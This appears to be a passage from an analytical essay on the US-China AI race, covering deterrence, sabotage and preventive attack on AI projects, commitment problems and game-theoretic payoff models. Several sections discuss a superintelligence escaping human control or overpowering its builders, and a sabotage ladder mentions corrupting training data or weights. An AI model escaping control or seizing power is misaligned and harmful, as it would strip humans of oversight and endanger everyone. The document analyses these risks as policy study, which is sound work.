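They are right that ignorance is no reason for confidence, but Fearon doesn't rely only on ignorance. He names things that no intelligence could do, such as predicting a general's private coin toss without information about it. Unlike gorillas, who don't know which limits apply to humans, people know some of the limits that would apply to a superintelligence. Those limits would constrain it least where the defence depends on human beings. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 paper titled *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*,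 and blackmail could be more effective than persuasion. Turning the crews of several submarines at once is much harder than turning one officer, but no law of physics rules it out.

The reply therefore justifies giving some weight to unknown methods of attack, but it doesn't establish how much. It also helps the argument for racing less than it might seem. That argument depends on a superintelligence strong enough to get past every Chinese defence but still obedient to Washington. Fearon observes that if AI could acquire godlike powers, people couldn't trust even their own government with it, and the rational course would be to stop everyone from building it.

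### If deterrence holds, and if it fails

Goldstein and Salib pose a dilemma for people who say that the winner of the AI race will rule the world. If AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner won't rule the world, because it still can't conquer a country that is able to destroy it. If AGI undermines deterrence, everyone is in danger regardless of who wins, since threatened states will take desperate measures to keep their ability to retaliate. One measure they discuss is a threat to explode a hidden stockpile at home and cause a nuclear winter, which no missile defence could prevent. (The threat may be weaker than they suggest, since most models of nuclear winter depend on smoke from burning cities.)

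The second half of the dilemma is less certain than the first. A leader that could disarm its rivals without warning might be quite safe, and the danger would fall on its rivals. Goldstein and Salib accept that such a country could demand tribute or annex territory, the outcome that proponents of racing want to avoid. The danger to everyone comes mainly before a leader has this ability, or when a leader wrongly thinks it does. Geist and Lohn warn that a tracking system that nearly works could be more dangerous than one that works, and that a rival's belief in the system is enough to create the danger. During a crisis, a government that expected to lose its missiles might launch them first. Rendall and colleagues make the same point about unfounded fears of a first strike.

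The loser of the AI race would also face serious problems under the first half of the dilemma. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States would not risk its own cities over that war. Goldstein and Salib expect a country with far better AI to win proxy wars and conflicts over distant interests, as long as it does not threaten the survival of another nuclear power. They doubt, for example, that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. If the United States lost the AI race, it could no longer police the world, but it could still defend its own territory.

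American allies would be in a worse position than the United States. Denis Healey, Britain's defence minister in the 1960s, said that a 5 percent chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but that it took 95 percent to reassure the Europeans. If China could defeat American forces in the western Pacific, Japan and South Korea would have to rely more heavily on an American promise to defend them even at the risk of a nuclear strike on Los Angeles. They might build their own bombs, which would give any state seeking a strategic monopoly two more arsenals to destroy.

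## Sabotage and preventive attack against the leading state

A state with a large lead in AI needs time to turn it into military power. Pimpale estimates two to five years for a disarming strike. Until then, its rivals still have working missiles, hackers and spies. If their leaders believe they will be helpless afterward, they have a reason to launch a preventive attack, which uses force or sabotage now to stop another state from becoming stronger later. Even a false belief could cause such an attack, so a state could lose its lead in AI because its rivals overestimated the military power it would bring.

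### Why a promise of restraint would not help

The leader could promise never to use its future power against its rivals, but nothing would force it to keep the promise once it had that power. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon showed in 1995 that it can cause war even between rational states that both know they would be better off avoiding it.

Suppose that two states want control of the same sea lane for the next eleven years. If they fight now, each has a 50 percent chance of winning the whole lane for the whole period, and each loses the equivalent of one year of control by fighting. War is therefore worth 4.5 years of control to each side, and an even split is worth 5.5, so both prefer to split. But one state is about to gain much better AI, which from next year will cut the other's chance of winning a war to 5 percent. The declining state can then expect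 at most half a year of control from the remaining ten years, because the rising state has no reason to concede more than its rival could take by force. Even if the rising state hands over the entire lane for the first year, peace is worth only 1.5 years to the declining state, so it does better by attacking now.

If the declining state's chance of winning would fall only to 48 percent, a war next year would still be worth 3.8 years of control to it, and adding a one-year concession would be enough to keep the peace. The commitment problem leads to war only when the expected shift in power is large and fast, as it would be if one state were about to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

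Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, doubt that Russia would be reassured by an American promise to use a superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, considers a way to make such a promise binding. The United States could build its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow a foreign government, and to block anyone from creating an AI without the same rule. But China would have to check every copy, including any undisclosed ones, and the United States may not want to accept such a strict constraint.

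### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for dominance through AI, and think the prospect of sabotage can deter states from trying. They call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. They believe the great powers are already in this position, though governments would have to work to keep it stable.

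A government has two reasons to attack a rival's AI project. If the rival loses control of its AI, the AI might threaten everyone, and if the rival keeps control, it might gain a strategic monopoly. The attacker doesn't need to know which will happen. Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", their term for AI research done entirely by AI systems, which could set off an intelligence explosion.

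"Superintelligence Strategy" arranges the possible attacks on an escalation ladder, so that a state can begin with the mildest and stop when its rival backs down.

| Step | Examples | What the target would probably notice |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages; breaking into their phones | Nothing |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupting training data or weights; making chips fail more often | A disappointing model or a run of faults |
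| Overt cyberattack | Disabling a data centre's cooling or power; deleting code | A shutdown with an obvious cause |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or their power plants | An act of war |
| Wider hostilities | Striking many data centres; threatening assets unrelated to AI | A conflict no longer limited to one project |

Covert sabotage can be hard to detect because training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so a developer may blame a poor result on bad luck.

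On this account, the threat deters governments because AI projects are hard to protect, and a government that expects to lose its project just before it succeeds has little reason to start. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build and push the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could sabotage it during construction, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and bribed employees.

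Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliation after an attack, MAIM relies on attacking before the dangerous AI exists. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. To keep sabotage from turning into war, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to tell each other what they would attack and how, build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections. They also want states to agree not to harden their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences by treaty in 1972. They hope the standoff will last long enough for states to work out how to verify each other's projects.

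### Whether the threat would work

Nuclear deterrence has an unmistakable trigger, the launch of a weapon. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that AI development has no equivalent. The United States could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. David Abecassis, in *Refining MAIM* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that fully automated research comes too late to be a useful threshold. AI that can program by itself is an ordinary commercial product, and the step from there to a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal could be very short.

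Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, under most projections, rivals would have months or years between full automation and superintelligence. They also argue that threats don't need precise thresholds. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without defining "sufficiently", and no state has tested that threat. A state could also use mild sabotage to warn a rival that it had gone too far.

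A cyberattack on a power grid happens at an identifiable time, however, whereas the automation of AI research is gradual. By October 2026, AI was already making Anthropic's progress perhaps 1.7 times as fast, but there was no clear point at which ordinary assistance would become a bid for dominance. An ambiguous threat may make a government more cautious, but it is poorly suited to stopping a process that changes little from month to month.

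Poor visibility makes the problem worse. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, since a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't yet see. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies will spy on AI companies anyway and that security at most laboratories is lax. Spies could probably confirm that a project exists and how many chips it uses. But even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could only estimate that the company's speed-up was between 1.3 and 3 times. A foreign agency would rarely see as much, and it would have to judge whether the project was two months or two years from dominance.

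Even well-timed sabotage might only delay the project, because developers can go back to an earlier copy of a corrupted model. By Abecassis's figures, the Stuxnet virus probably damaged only 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges within its reach. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other's projects, but neither stopped its own. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that the threat of attack may fail even if everyone believes it. A state that gives up its programme loses the same thing it would lose in an attack, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the state would still have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that threats aimed at the riskiest methods could push it toward safer ones.

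Rehman and his co-authors are right that delay is a weak deterrent, but it can still be effective as sabotage because a trailing state doesn't have to stop the leader for good. If it is six months behind, delaying the leader by six months closes the gap. The critics' argument therefore weakens the case for MAIM as a way to keep the peace more than it weakens the claim that rivals could cut short a lead.

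How much delay an attack could cause depends on how widely the leader has spread its chips. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier AI needs huge, hot data centres that are hard to hide or bury, while Wildeford and Delaney expect distributed training to make single sites less important. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took under 10^26 operations each to train, which somewhat supports the second view. About 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running at 40 percent of their peak speed, could perform 10^26 operations in 100 days, and American companies own millions of comparable chips. If an attacker hit only the few largest sites, many others could still train such a model. If the United States has 11 times as much computing power as China, China would have to destroy about 91 percent of American computing power to reduce it to China's level. The leader would still lose time moving its work, and automated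 research needs a great deal of computing power for experiments as well as for training.

An attack on that scale would be a war, and the United States might respond with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response even to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman, writing a few months earlier, thought an attacker might still take that risk. The United States would also want to avoid a nuclear exchange, so the attacker might expect that a limited strike would not escalate.

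Suppose that Chinese leaders consider American domination and nuclear war equally bad. They see a 40 percent chance that American AI will leave them defenceless, and think an attack would halve that chance. They should then attack only if they put the risk of causing a nuclear war below 20 percent. Covert sabotage might well carry a risk that low, but firing missiles at data centres in Virginia probably wouldn't. The safest attacks for a nuclear power to make therefore do the least damage.

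Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 percent chance that it will then take action severe enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States will then back down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. The first two estimates matter more to a state that hopes to keep a lead of months, because together they imply a 42 percent chance of serious sabotage, whether or not the United States backs down afterwards. These estimates are one analyst's judgement, but a lower figure would still be a large risk to a national strategy.

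### When a state would attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) reach the more reassuring conclusion that war over AGI is unlikely in absolute terms. According to the later report, which Clark (2025) quotes at length in *Import AI 430*, the danger depends on the shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, how much the attacker would lose by it, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable.

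The worst case is a preventive attack, which leaders of a trailing state might launch only if they believed that the shift in power would be decisive and permanent, that it would leave them at the mercy of an enemy bent on their destruction, and that force could prevent it without starting a general war. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, they are more likely to think they have time to catch up, so they are under less pressure to attack. Slow diffusion would therefore make it safer to be ahead, though it also weakens the case that the lead would bring a decisive advantage.

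*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, Burdette and Demelash's final report, finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This is plausible because a state that already has AGI knows what it stands to lose and may have better weapons, whereas a trailing state has to attack a stronger opponent over a technology that doesn't exist yet. The leader may therefore be more dangerous than its rivals, since destroying other AI projects could make a temporary lead last. Its rivals can foresee this, which gives them another reason to attack first.

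RAND researchers recommend the opposite of *Superintelligence Strategy*. Burdette and Demelash favour dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, which would make an attack less likely to succeed and so less tempting. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, and put avoiding disaster ahead of winning a race. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that rivals would read fortification as preparation for a bid for monopoly. A bunker discourages attack once it is finished, but during construction it gives a rival a reason to attack before it is complete. Dispersal has less of this problem, because companies already spread their data centres for commercial reasons.

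*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* likewise rejects threats of preventive war in favour of mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Assurance is the hardest of the three to achieve if superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, because the leading state would struggle to make a credible promise not to use it. If superintelligence would probably give only a conventional advantage, a rival with nuclear weapons has less to fear from a broken promise.

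Past preventive attacks on nuclear programmes have been against countries that had no nuclear weapons. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment sites in 2025. American officials seriously considered crippling China's programme in the early 1960s but held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, neither of which has nuclear weapons. Ukraine's 2025 raid on bombers in Russia, which does have nuclear weapons, is a partial exception. Russia didn't respond with nuclear weapons, but the two countries had already been at war for more than three years.

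Rendall and colleagues see reasons both to doubt and to fear that a state would attack a rival's superintelligence programme. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and nobody knows whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's programme. It is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research. Yet in the Cuban missile crisis the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war rather than let the balance of power shift. Either country might accept such a risk over superintelligence, especially if it could see that its rival's AI was in an intelligence explosion.

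American analysts are already considering sabotage and preventive attack. In August 2026, Jacob Stokes of CNAS urged Washington to study how it might stop China from reaching AGI first, by diplomacy, espionage, cyberattack or, in the extreme, strikes on Chinese data centres. This was a contingency plan in case the United States loses its current lead. If American analysts think such strikes are worth planning for while their country is ahead, Chinese planners have at least as much reason to consider them.

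The United States and China could go to war over Taiwan without either deciding to attack an AI project. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues fear that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in fighting. Delaney adds that attacks on American data centres would seem much less outlandish once a war had begun. Cutting off Taiwan's chips would hurt the United States more than China, which already has trouble buying them. But a cutoff would do little against a lead that becomes decisive within months, because the chips already in American data centres would keep running.

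### Three ways to escape an attack

Katzke and Futerman argue that a state can race to superintelligence without serious risk of a great-power war only if its rivals don't understand what superintelligence would mean, don't know how close the state's project is to succeeding, or think they can win the race themselves.

China doesn't fit the first description well. Americans have written openly for years, in essays and official reports, about the hope of military superiority. After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, Axios reported that the two governments would open an AI dialogue and a channel for incidents. But China may understand that AI is important without expecting it to end China's independence. Delaney thinks that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence, and Rendall and colleagues find that China does not yet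 appear determined to race.

Katzke and Futerman say that if a rival didn't recognize the threat from superintelligence, there would also be no reason to race. That doesn't quite follow, because Chinese companies could build superintelligence for profit while their government saw no cause for alarm. It is therefore more plausible than they allow that the United States could have a reason to race without facing sabotage or attack, but an obvious American breakthrough could very quickly alarm the Chinese government.

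Secrecy is harder to assess. Katzke and Futerman expect China to notice a project's energy use, buildings, supply chains and staff, and a new data centre would be hard to hide from satellites. But an intelligence explosion in software could happen on chips a company already uses for ordinary work. Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly have internal models far stronger than their public ones, so outsiders already can't see the frontier directly, though the world learned of those models from a news report, apparently because employees talked. A company might hide a breakthrough for weeks, but probably not for the years it would take to build interceptors and drones. Good security also makes a project look more threatening to China, which has less reason to attack if it can keep pace by stealing the results.

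The third escape requires a close race. In 2026 most estimates put Chinese models three to nine months behind, close enough for Beijing to hope to catch up. American policy aims to widen the gap, and Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months. The better export controls work, the less reason China has to believe that it can win by research alone. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, warns that a close race also creates another danger, because each side could launch an unfinished and unsafe system for fear that the other will do so first. Katzke and Futerman observe that such a race would also leave no time for the safety work that a lead is supposed to make possible.

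Their list omits some reasons China might hold back. Even if it doesn't expect to win, China might not attack because it expects to catch up soon, trusts its nuclear deterrent, or fears American retaliation. These possibilities make an attack less likely, but the first two don't help someone who wants a decisive advantage. If China is right that it can catch up or that its deterrent will hold, the American lead isn't decisive. The lead could become decisive only if China is wrong and doesn't realise it in time.

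### How long the leader would be vulnerable

The longer the leader's preparations take, the greater the total risk of sabotage. The table shows the leader's chance of completing them if the chance of sabotage that wipes out its lead is 1 or 5 percent each month.

| Time the leader needs | 1 percent risk a month | 5 percent risk a month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 97% | 86% |
| 2 years | 79% | 29% |
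| 5 years | 55% | 5% |

Nobody knows the actual risk of sabotage or attack. It would probably rise as rivals noticed the leader's preparations, but it could fall if the leader first used its AI to improve its own cyber defences. Even so, an advantage that takes years to build is much harder to obtain than one that appears overnight. Against nuclear powers, almost any advantage that requires factories, such as mass missile defence, would take years to build. The leader could launch a disabling cyberattack much sooner, but would probably have to follow it with a physical strike.

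A leading state that wants to outrun sabotage therefore needs very rapid progress. Katzke and Futerman point out that rapid progress would also leave engineers the least time to develop ways of controlling the AI, and that a system strong enough to defeat every other military could overpower the state that built it.

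## Whether racing follows if the premise is true, false or uncertain

Suppose rivals fail to copy or sabotage a leading state's AI, their nuclear weapons no longer deter that state, and its superintelligence gives it a decisive strategic advantage. Whether a state should race for that advantage still depends on what its rival will do and how likely the race is to end in disaster. Game theorists analyse such choices by scoring each outcome, then working out which option is best for a player against each choice the other might make.

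### If superintelligence is decisive

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the proponents' view as a prisoner's dilemma. The table gives the American scores, and China faces the same choice with the roles swapped.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3 | 0 |
| United States races | 4 | 2 |

If China holds back, the United States scores 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States scores 2 by racing too and 0 by letting China win. Racing is better either way, which makes it a dominant strategy. China reasons the same way, so both race and each scores 2, although each would have scored 3 if both had held back. Promising to hold back doesn't help, because each side would gain by breaking its promise.

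Critics of racing often reply that a race is more dangerous than its supporters admit. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count five routes to catastrophe: AI that escapes control, misuse by whoever does control it, preventive war, a cascade of social breakdowns, and a gradual handover of power to machines. Solving alignment would deal only with the first. Racing also leaves less time for alignment research. If it doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. AI systems that do research could make up some of the lost time, but a racing company would want them to work on its next model.

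In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage says that AI companies were already cutting corners by 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had each stated in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Companies had sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but now they were giving outside testers days or weeks. Brundage concedes that better testing methods explain part of the change.

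To reflect these dangers, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cut the score for a mutual race from 2 to 1. The United States still scores one point more by racing than by holding back, whether China holds back (4 against 3) or races (1 against 0), so racing is still its dominant strategy. Both countries end up worse off than in the first version, but neither has a reason to stop alone. Someone can therefore believe everything the critics say about the dangers of a two-sided race and still conclude that their own country should take part.

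The game changes if a mutual race is worse than defeat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise this possibility in a footnote, since human extinction may be much worse than Chinese domination. The best reply to a racing rival is then to give way, as in the game of chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other. But each country would still prefer the other to give way. It might start a huge programme that it can't easily cancel, just to convince its rival that it won't back down.

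### Why winning alone might be worse than restraint

Katzke and Futerman argue that the country that wins the race is in danger too. They describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each country does best if both hold back but would rather race than hold back alone. Suppose a country scores 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. The United States then scores lower if it breaks an agreement that China is keeping. It should hold back if it thinks China is more than 50 percent likely to do the same, because at 50 percent both options have an expected score of 2.

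Their ordering follows from the premise that superintelligence is decisive. An AI that can find every Chinese missile and shut down Chinese command systems could do the same to American ones. If it escaped control, the United States would be as helpless as after a Chinese victory. A weaker AI that escaped might do great damage, but the armed forces could still fight it.

Katzke and Futerman think the premise also makes an AI more likely to escape human control. A decisive AI would have to beat every rival AI system as well as today's armed forces, which would require very fast progress. Engineers would then have little time to discover that a control method that worked on one system fails on its successor. Competition would make this worse by drawing people and chips away from work on control.

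Even if the engineers succeed, the few executives or officials who give the AI its orders could use a system capable of defeating China against Congress, the courts and the rest of the US government. Aschenbrenner warns in *Situational Awareness* that a dictator's robot police and soldiers would never rebel, and Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly could create dictators at home too. Katzke and Futerman compare a safe system to a soldier who refuses illegal orders. Lawmakers and the public would have to agree on which orders the AI should refuse, and a rushed, secret project would give them little chance to do so.

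These are good reasons to think that winning alone is risky, but a trust dilemma also requires that winning alone be worse than mutual restraint. Suppose a government values catastrophe at 0, safe domination of the world at 100, and mutual restraint at 80. It should prefer mutual restraint if racing alone carries more than a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. If it values mutual restraint at 95, because it mostly wants to be left alone, a risk above 5 percent is enough.

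Katzke and Futerman assume governments of the second kind, which care more about survival than conquest. This assumption is fair in a criticism of the usual case for racing, since most American proponents say they want to prevent Chinese domination, not to dominate China. But many of them think China's leaders are more ambitious. If they are right, China might race even if it expected the United States to hold back, and American restraint would be a mistake unless a mutual race was worse than defeat.

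The payoffs in this debate differ mainly in the value of mutual restraint. The United States should hold back if the probability that China will do so exceeds the figure in the last column of the table.

| Version | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Hold back if China is this likely to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Never |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, with a more dangerous race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Never |
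| The same, with a less certain prize | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Only a tie, at 100% |
| The same, with the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | More than 33% |
| Trust dilemma above | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | More than 50% |
| Katzke and Futerman's own scores | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | More than 11% |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing stops being dominant once they lower the value of racing alone to 3. But racing is still never worse than holding back at that value, and it is better if there is any chance that China races. Their conclusion depends on the next step, where they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation would reduce the dangers of AI. That seems reasonable if cooperation works, but whether it would work is one of the main points in dispute. They also ask readers to take only the order of their numbers seriously, but the percentages in the last column depend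 on the exact values.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which even a defensive state would race. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States stops, and it considers that as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. An agreement would reverse the decision if it cut the chance of Chinese development below 10 percent, so inspectors wouldn't have to catch every violation.

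Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They think no rival is certain to, and that a country's own choice affects the odds. An American crash programme would suggest to Beijing that restraint is hopeless, while American restraint would leave time to negotiate. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is racing, and add that Washington has itself allowed sales of some powerful Nvidia chips to China. This is evidence of today's intentions, but much weaker evidence of what either government would do after a breakthrough. A forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, also disputes the popular argument that "if we don't build it, they will".

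### How large a catastrophe would justify a pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) combines more of these considerations in one model. Two states each choose to race or pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe for everyone if the winner raced, and none if it paused. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C, where C can be larger than the value of a safe victory. W measures the winner's advantage, from 0 for none to 1 for winner takes all. The parameter σ measures how much luck affects who wins.

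For two equally capable states, their formulas give these thresholds:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Luck (σ) | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |

In the first row, both states race if C is below 1.6 and both pause if it is above 8.9. Between those values, each does what it expects the other to do, as in a trust dilemma. Both thresholds are lower if the winner's advantage is smaller. They are also lower if luck plays a larger part, because cutting corners then improves a state's chance of winning by less.

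The model assumes that a pause removes all the risk, which favors pausing. If cautious development were also dangerous, the thresholds would be higher. Even with a pause, one of the states always ends up with superintelligence, so the model is better evidence for slower, safer development than for an agreement never to build superintelligence.

### Breakout and the healthy lead

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that an agreement on mutual restraint in AI wouldn't last because it would be like complete nuclear disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union could safely cut their arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so a side that secretly built some more would gain little. If both had gone down to zero, a few hidden bombs could have given one side an enormous advantage. Similarly, if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, either side could win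 by secretly starting a crash programme, and each would fear that the other had already started one.

In a trust dilemma, neither side wants to break out, because even a successful breakout is worse than continued restraint. Katzke and Futerman therefore expect modest verification to be enough. But each government would have to believe the other sees the dangers the same way. A leader who thought his own engineers could easily control a superintelligence would again face a prisoner's dilemma, and his rival might not know he thought so.

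Whether racing follows also depends on how hard it is to detect a breakout. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who find that arms control works best when inspectors can tell a weapon from civilian technology and when the technology isn't used throughout a country's economy and armed forces. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, mainly because it would need the largest data centres. Vaynman and Volpe are less hopeful. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its military and civilian uses are often identical. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for instance with watermarks or separate hardware. This might help with weapons, but it would be much less useful against a laboratory that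 automates its own research on chips it already uses for commercial work.

Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a project would be easier to hide if better algorithms reduced the computing power it needs, or if developers could spread training over many sites. If algorithms keep improving about sixfold a year, then in two years, training a system that only the largest data centres can train today will take about one thirty-sixth as much computing power. Inspectors would then have to watch many more sites, so Aschenbrenner's worry about breakout would become more serious the longer an agreement lasts.

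Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a lead of about two years instead of a treaty. It could use part of that lead for safety, by pausing or by moving much of its computing power to alignment research. He would later offer China a deal that includes a promise not to interfere in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for safety rules.

The model by Roussel and colleagues gives this argument some support. In the winner-takes-all version, where luck plays little part and a catastrophe counts as a loss of 2, two evenly matched states that don't trust each other would both race. But if one state is far enough ahead to win 88 percent of the time when both make the same choice, it should pause even if the other races. Pausing cuts its chance of winning to 62 percent, but if it wins, it will win safely. A large lead can therefore make caution worthwhile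 even in a winner-takes-all contest, though it leaves a 38 percent chance that the reckless state wins.

How much of its lead a country can use for safety work depends on how quickly superintelligence becomes decisive. If superintelligence brings victory at once, perhaps through a cyberattack, a country two years ahead can use almost two years for safety. If the country needs another two to five years to build the sensors and interceptors for a disarming strike, as Pimpale estimates, it has no time to spare. The healthy-lead argument is therefore strongest if the first superintelligence is powerful enough to win immediately, but that kind of AI would also be the hardest to control and the most dangerous to lose control of.

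Most estimates in 2026 put the American lead at three to nine months, so a six-month delay would use up most or all of it. American companies also share the lead over China. If one laboratory stops for six months and an American competitor is one month behind, the competitor overtakes it. The US government could make every American laboratory pause together, but only by imposing the sort of rule that a racing state tries to avoid.

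Rendall and colleagues doubt that the present American government would use a lead to improve safety, because it has said it wants "global AI dominance" and has shown little interest in alignment. A future government might behave differently. Still, racing to gain a lead is dangerous immediately, while any safety benefit depends on somebody later deciding to slow down. A country that intends to use its lead to improve safety could make this more believable by passing a law in advance that requires the pause.

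### If superintelligence is not decisive

Countries can have an incentive to hurry even if superintelligence leaves the balance of power intact. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model a contest in which one country develops AGI first and gains more from it than the other. Both are likely to speed up if the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk of accelerated development. If the risk is larger, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. The benefit could consist of markets, influence over technical standards, diplomatic leverage and a stronger army, so two countries could get stuck in a prisoner's dilemma even if being first wouldn't bring world domination.

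Ordinary advantages, however, justify much less risk. Suppose racing raises a country's chance of being first by 15 percentage points. If coming second would be as bad as a catastrophe, the country could accept up to 15 points of added catastrophic risk. If coming second would be only 2 percent as bad, the country would still have a reason to want to be first, but it could accept at most 0.3 points of added risk.

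Even if the premise were false, a country would still have several reasons to want a lead. With better AI, it would have more to offer in negotiations, such as access to its models in exchange for inspections. It might win a conventional war, or prevent one, and its allies would probably feel safer. Its companies could shape the standards for everyone else's systems, although companies in a second-place country could do this too if their products were widely used. A lead would also leave more time for safety work, because a country that is nine months ahead can delay a release without losing customers or battles to a better foreign system.

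Katzke and Futerman distinguish this kind of general technological advantage, which they regard as the main aim of American policy in 2024, from a race to superintelligence. A country can pursue general advantage in many sectors at once, and can stop or slow one dangerous project without giving up the rest, so different measures make sense for the two.

| Measure | If the first superintelligence is decisive | If it is not |
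|---|---|---|
| Protecting algorithms and model weights | Essential, since theft could end the lead | Still useful against spies and criminals |
| Restricting chip exports | Worth very large economic and diplomatic costs | Worth it if the military benefit exceeds those costs |
| A crash programme to be first | Worth considering, if the added danger is small enough | Hard to justify over steady investment |
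| Skipping safety tests to save a few weeks | Defensible only if the race is very close and the tests unlikely to find much | No good reason for it |
| Building power plants and factories, and spreading AI through the economy | Probably too slow to decide the contest | The main way to come out ahead |

The last row reflects the view of Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* Wang expects Chinese laboratories to follow an American superintelligence closely. He would rather talk of winning "the AI future", which for the United States means producing more electricity, reviving manufacturing and getting companies to use AI well. Sam Roggeveen, who wrote the article, adds that being first to the atomic bomb mattered enormously in the Second World War, but that coming second, third or fourth mattered less in the Cold War.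 On this comparison, the value of being first depends both on the technology and on whether the United States and China are already fighting for survival.

Sarah Kreps offers a reason to hurry that doesn't require a decisive advantage. In her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, she argues that the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when governments don't know what their rivals' systems can do and assume the worst. Faster development would shorten this period. She also expects AGI to help governments avoid misunderstandings, for example by predicting how an adversary would interpret a blockade or where sanctions might lead to escalation. Her argument assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away and that governments can follow each other's progress through published tests and the size of their computing clusters.

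If AI that can replace the best human researchers arrives in 2027, a faster race would remove little ambiguity. Kreps's argument has more force on the later forecasts, but her own example counts against it. She cites the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962 as products of nuclear uncertainty. The worst of them came thirteen years after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, so the arrival of the technology didn't end the dangerous period. Racing would also encourage secrecy, while Kreps asks countries to treat AGI as shared infrastructure rather than a secret weapon. She is defending fast and open development, which a state trying to win a race would find hard to accept.

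### If nobody knows

A government probably has to decide before it knows whether superintelligence will be decisive. Supporters of racing can argue that it doesn't need to know, because even a small chance of permanent foreign domination is intolerable. Their claim can be tested by comparing the expected benefit of racing with its expected cost. Racing pays if

p · d · V > r · C

where:

- p is the chance that a decisive advantage is attainable;
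- d is the amount by which racing raises the chance that one's own state gets it instead of the rival;
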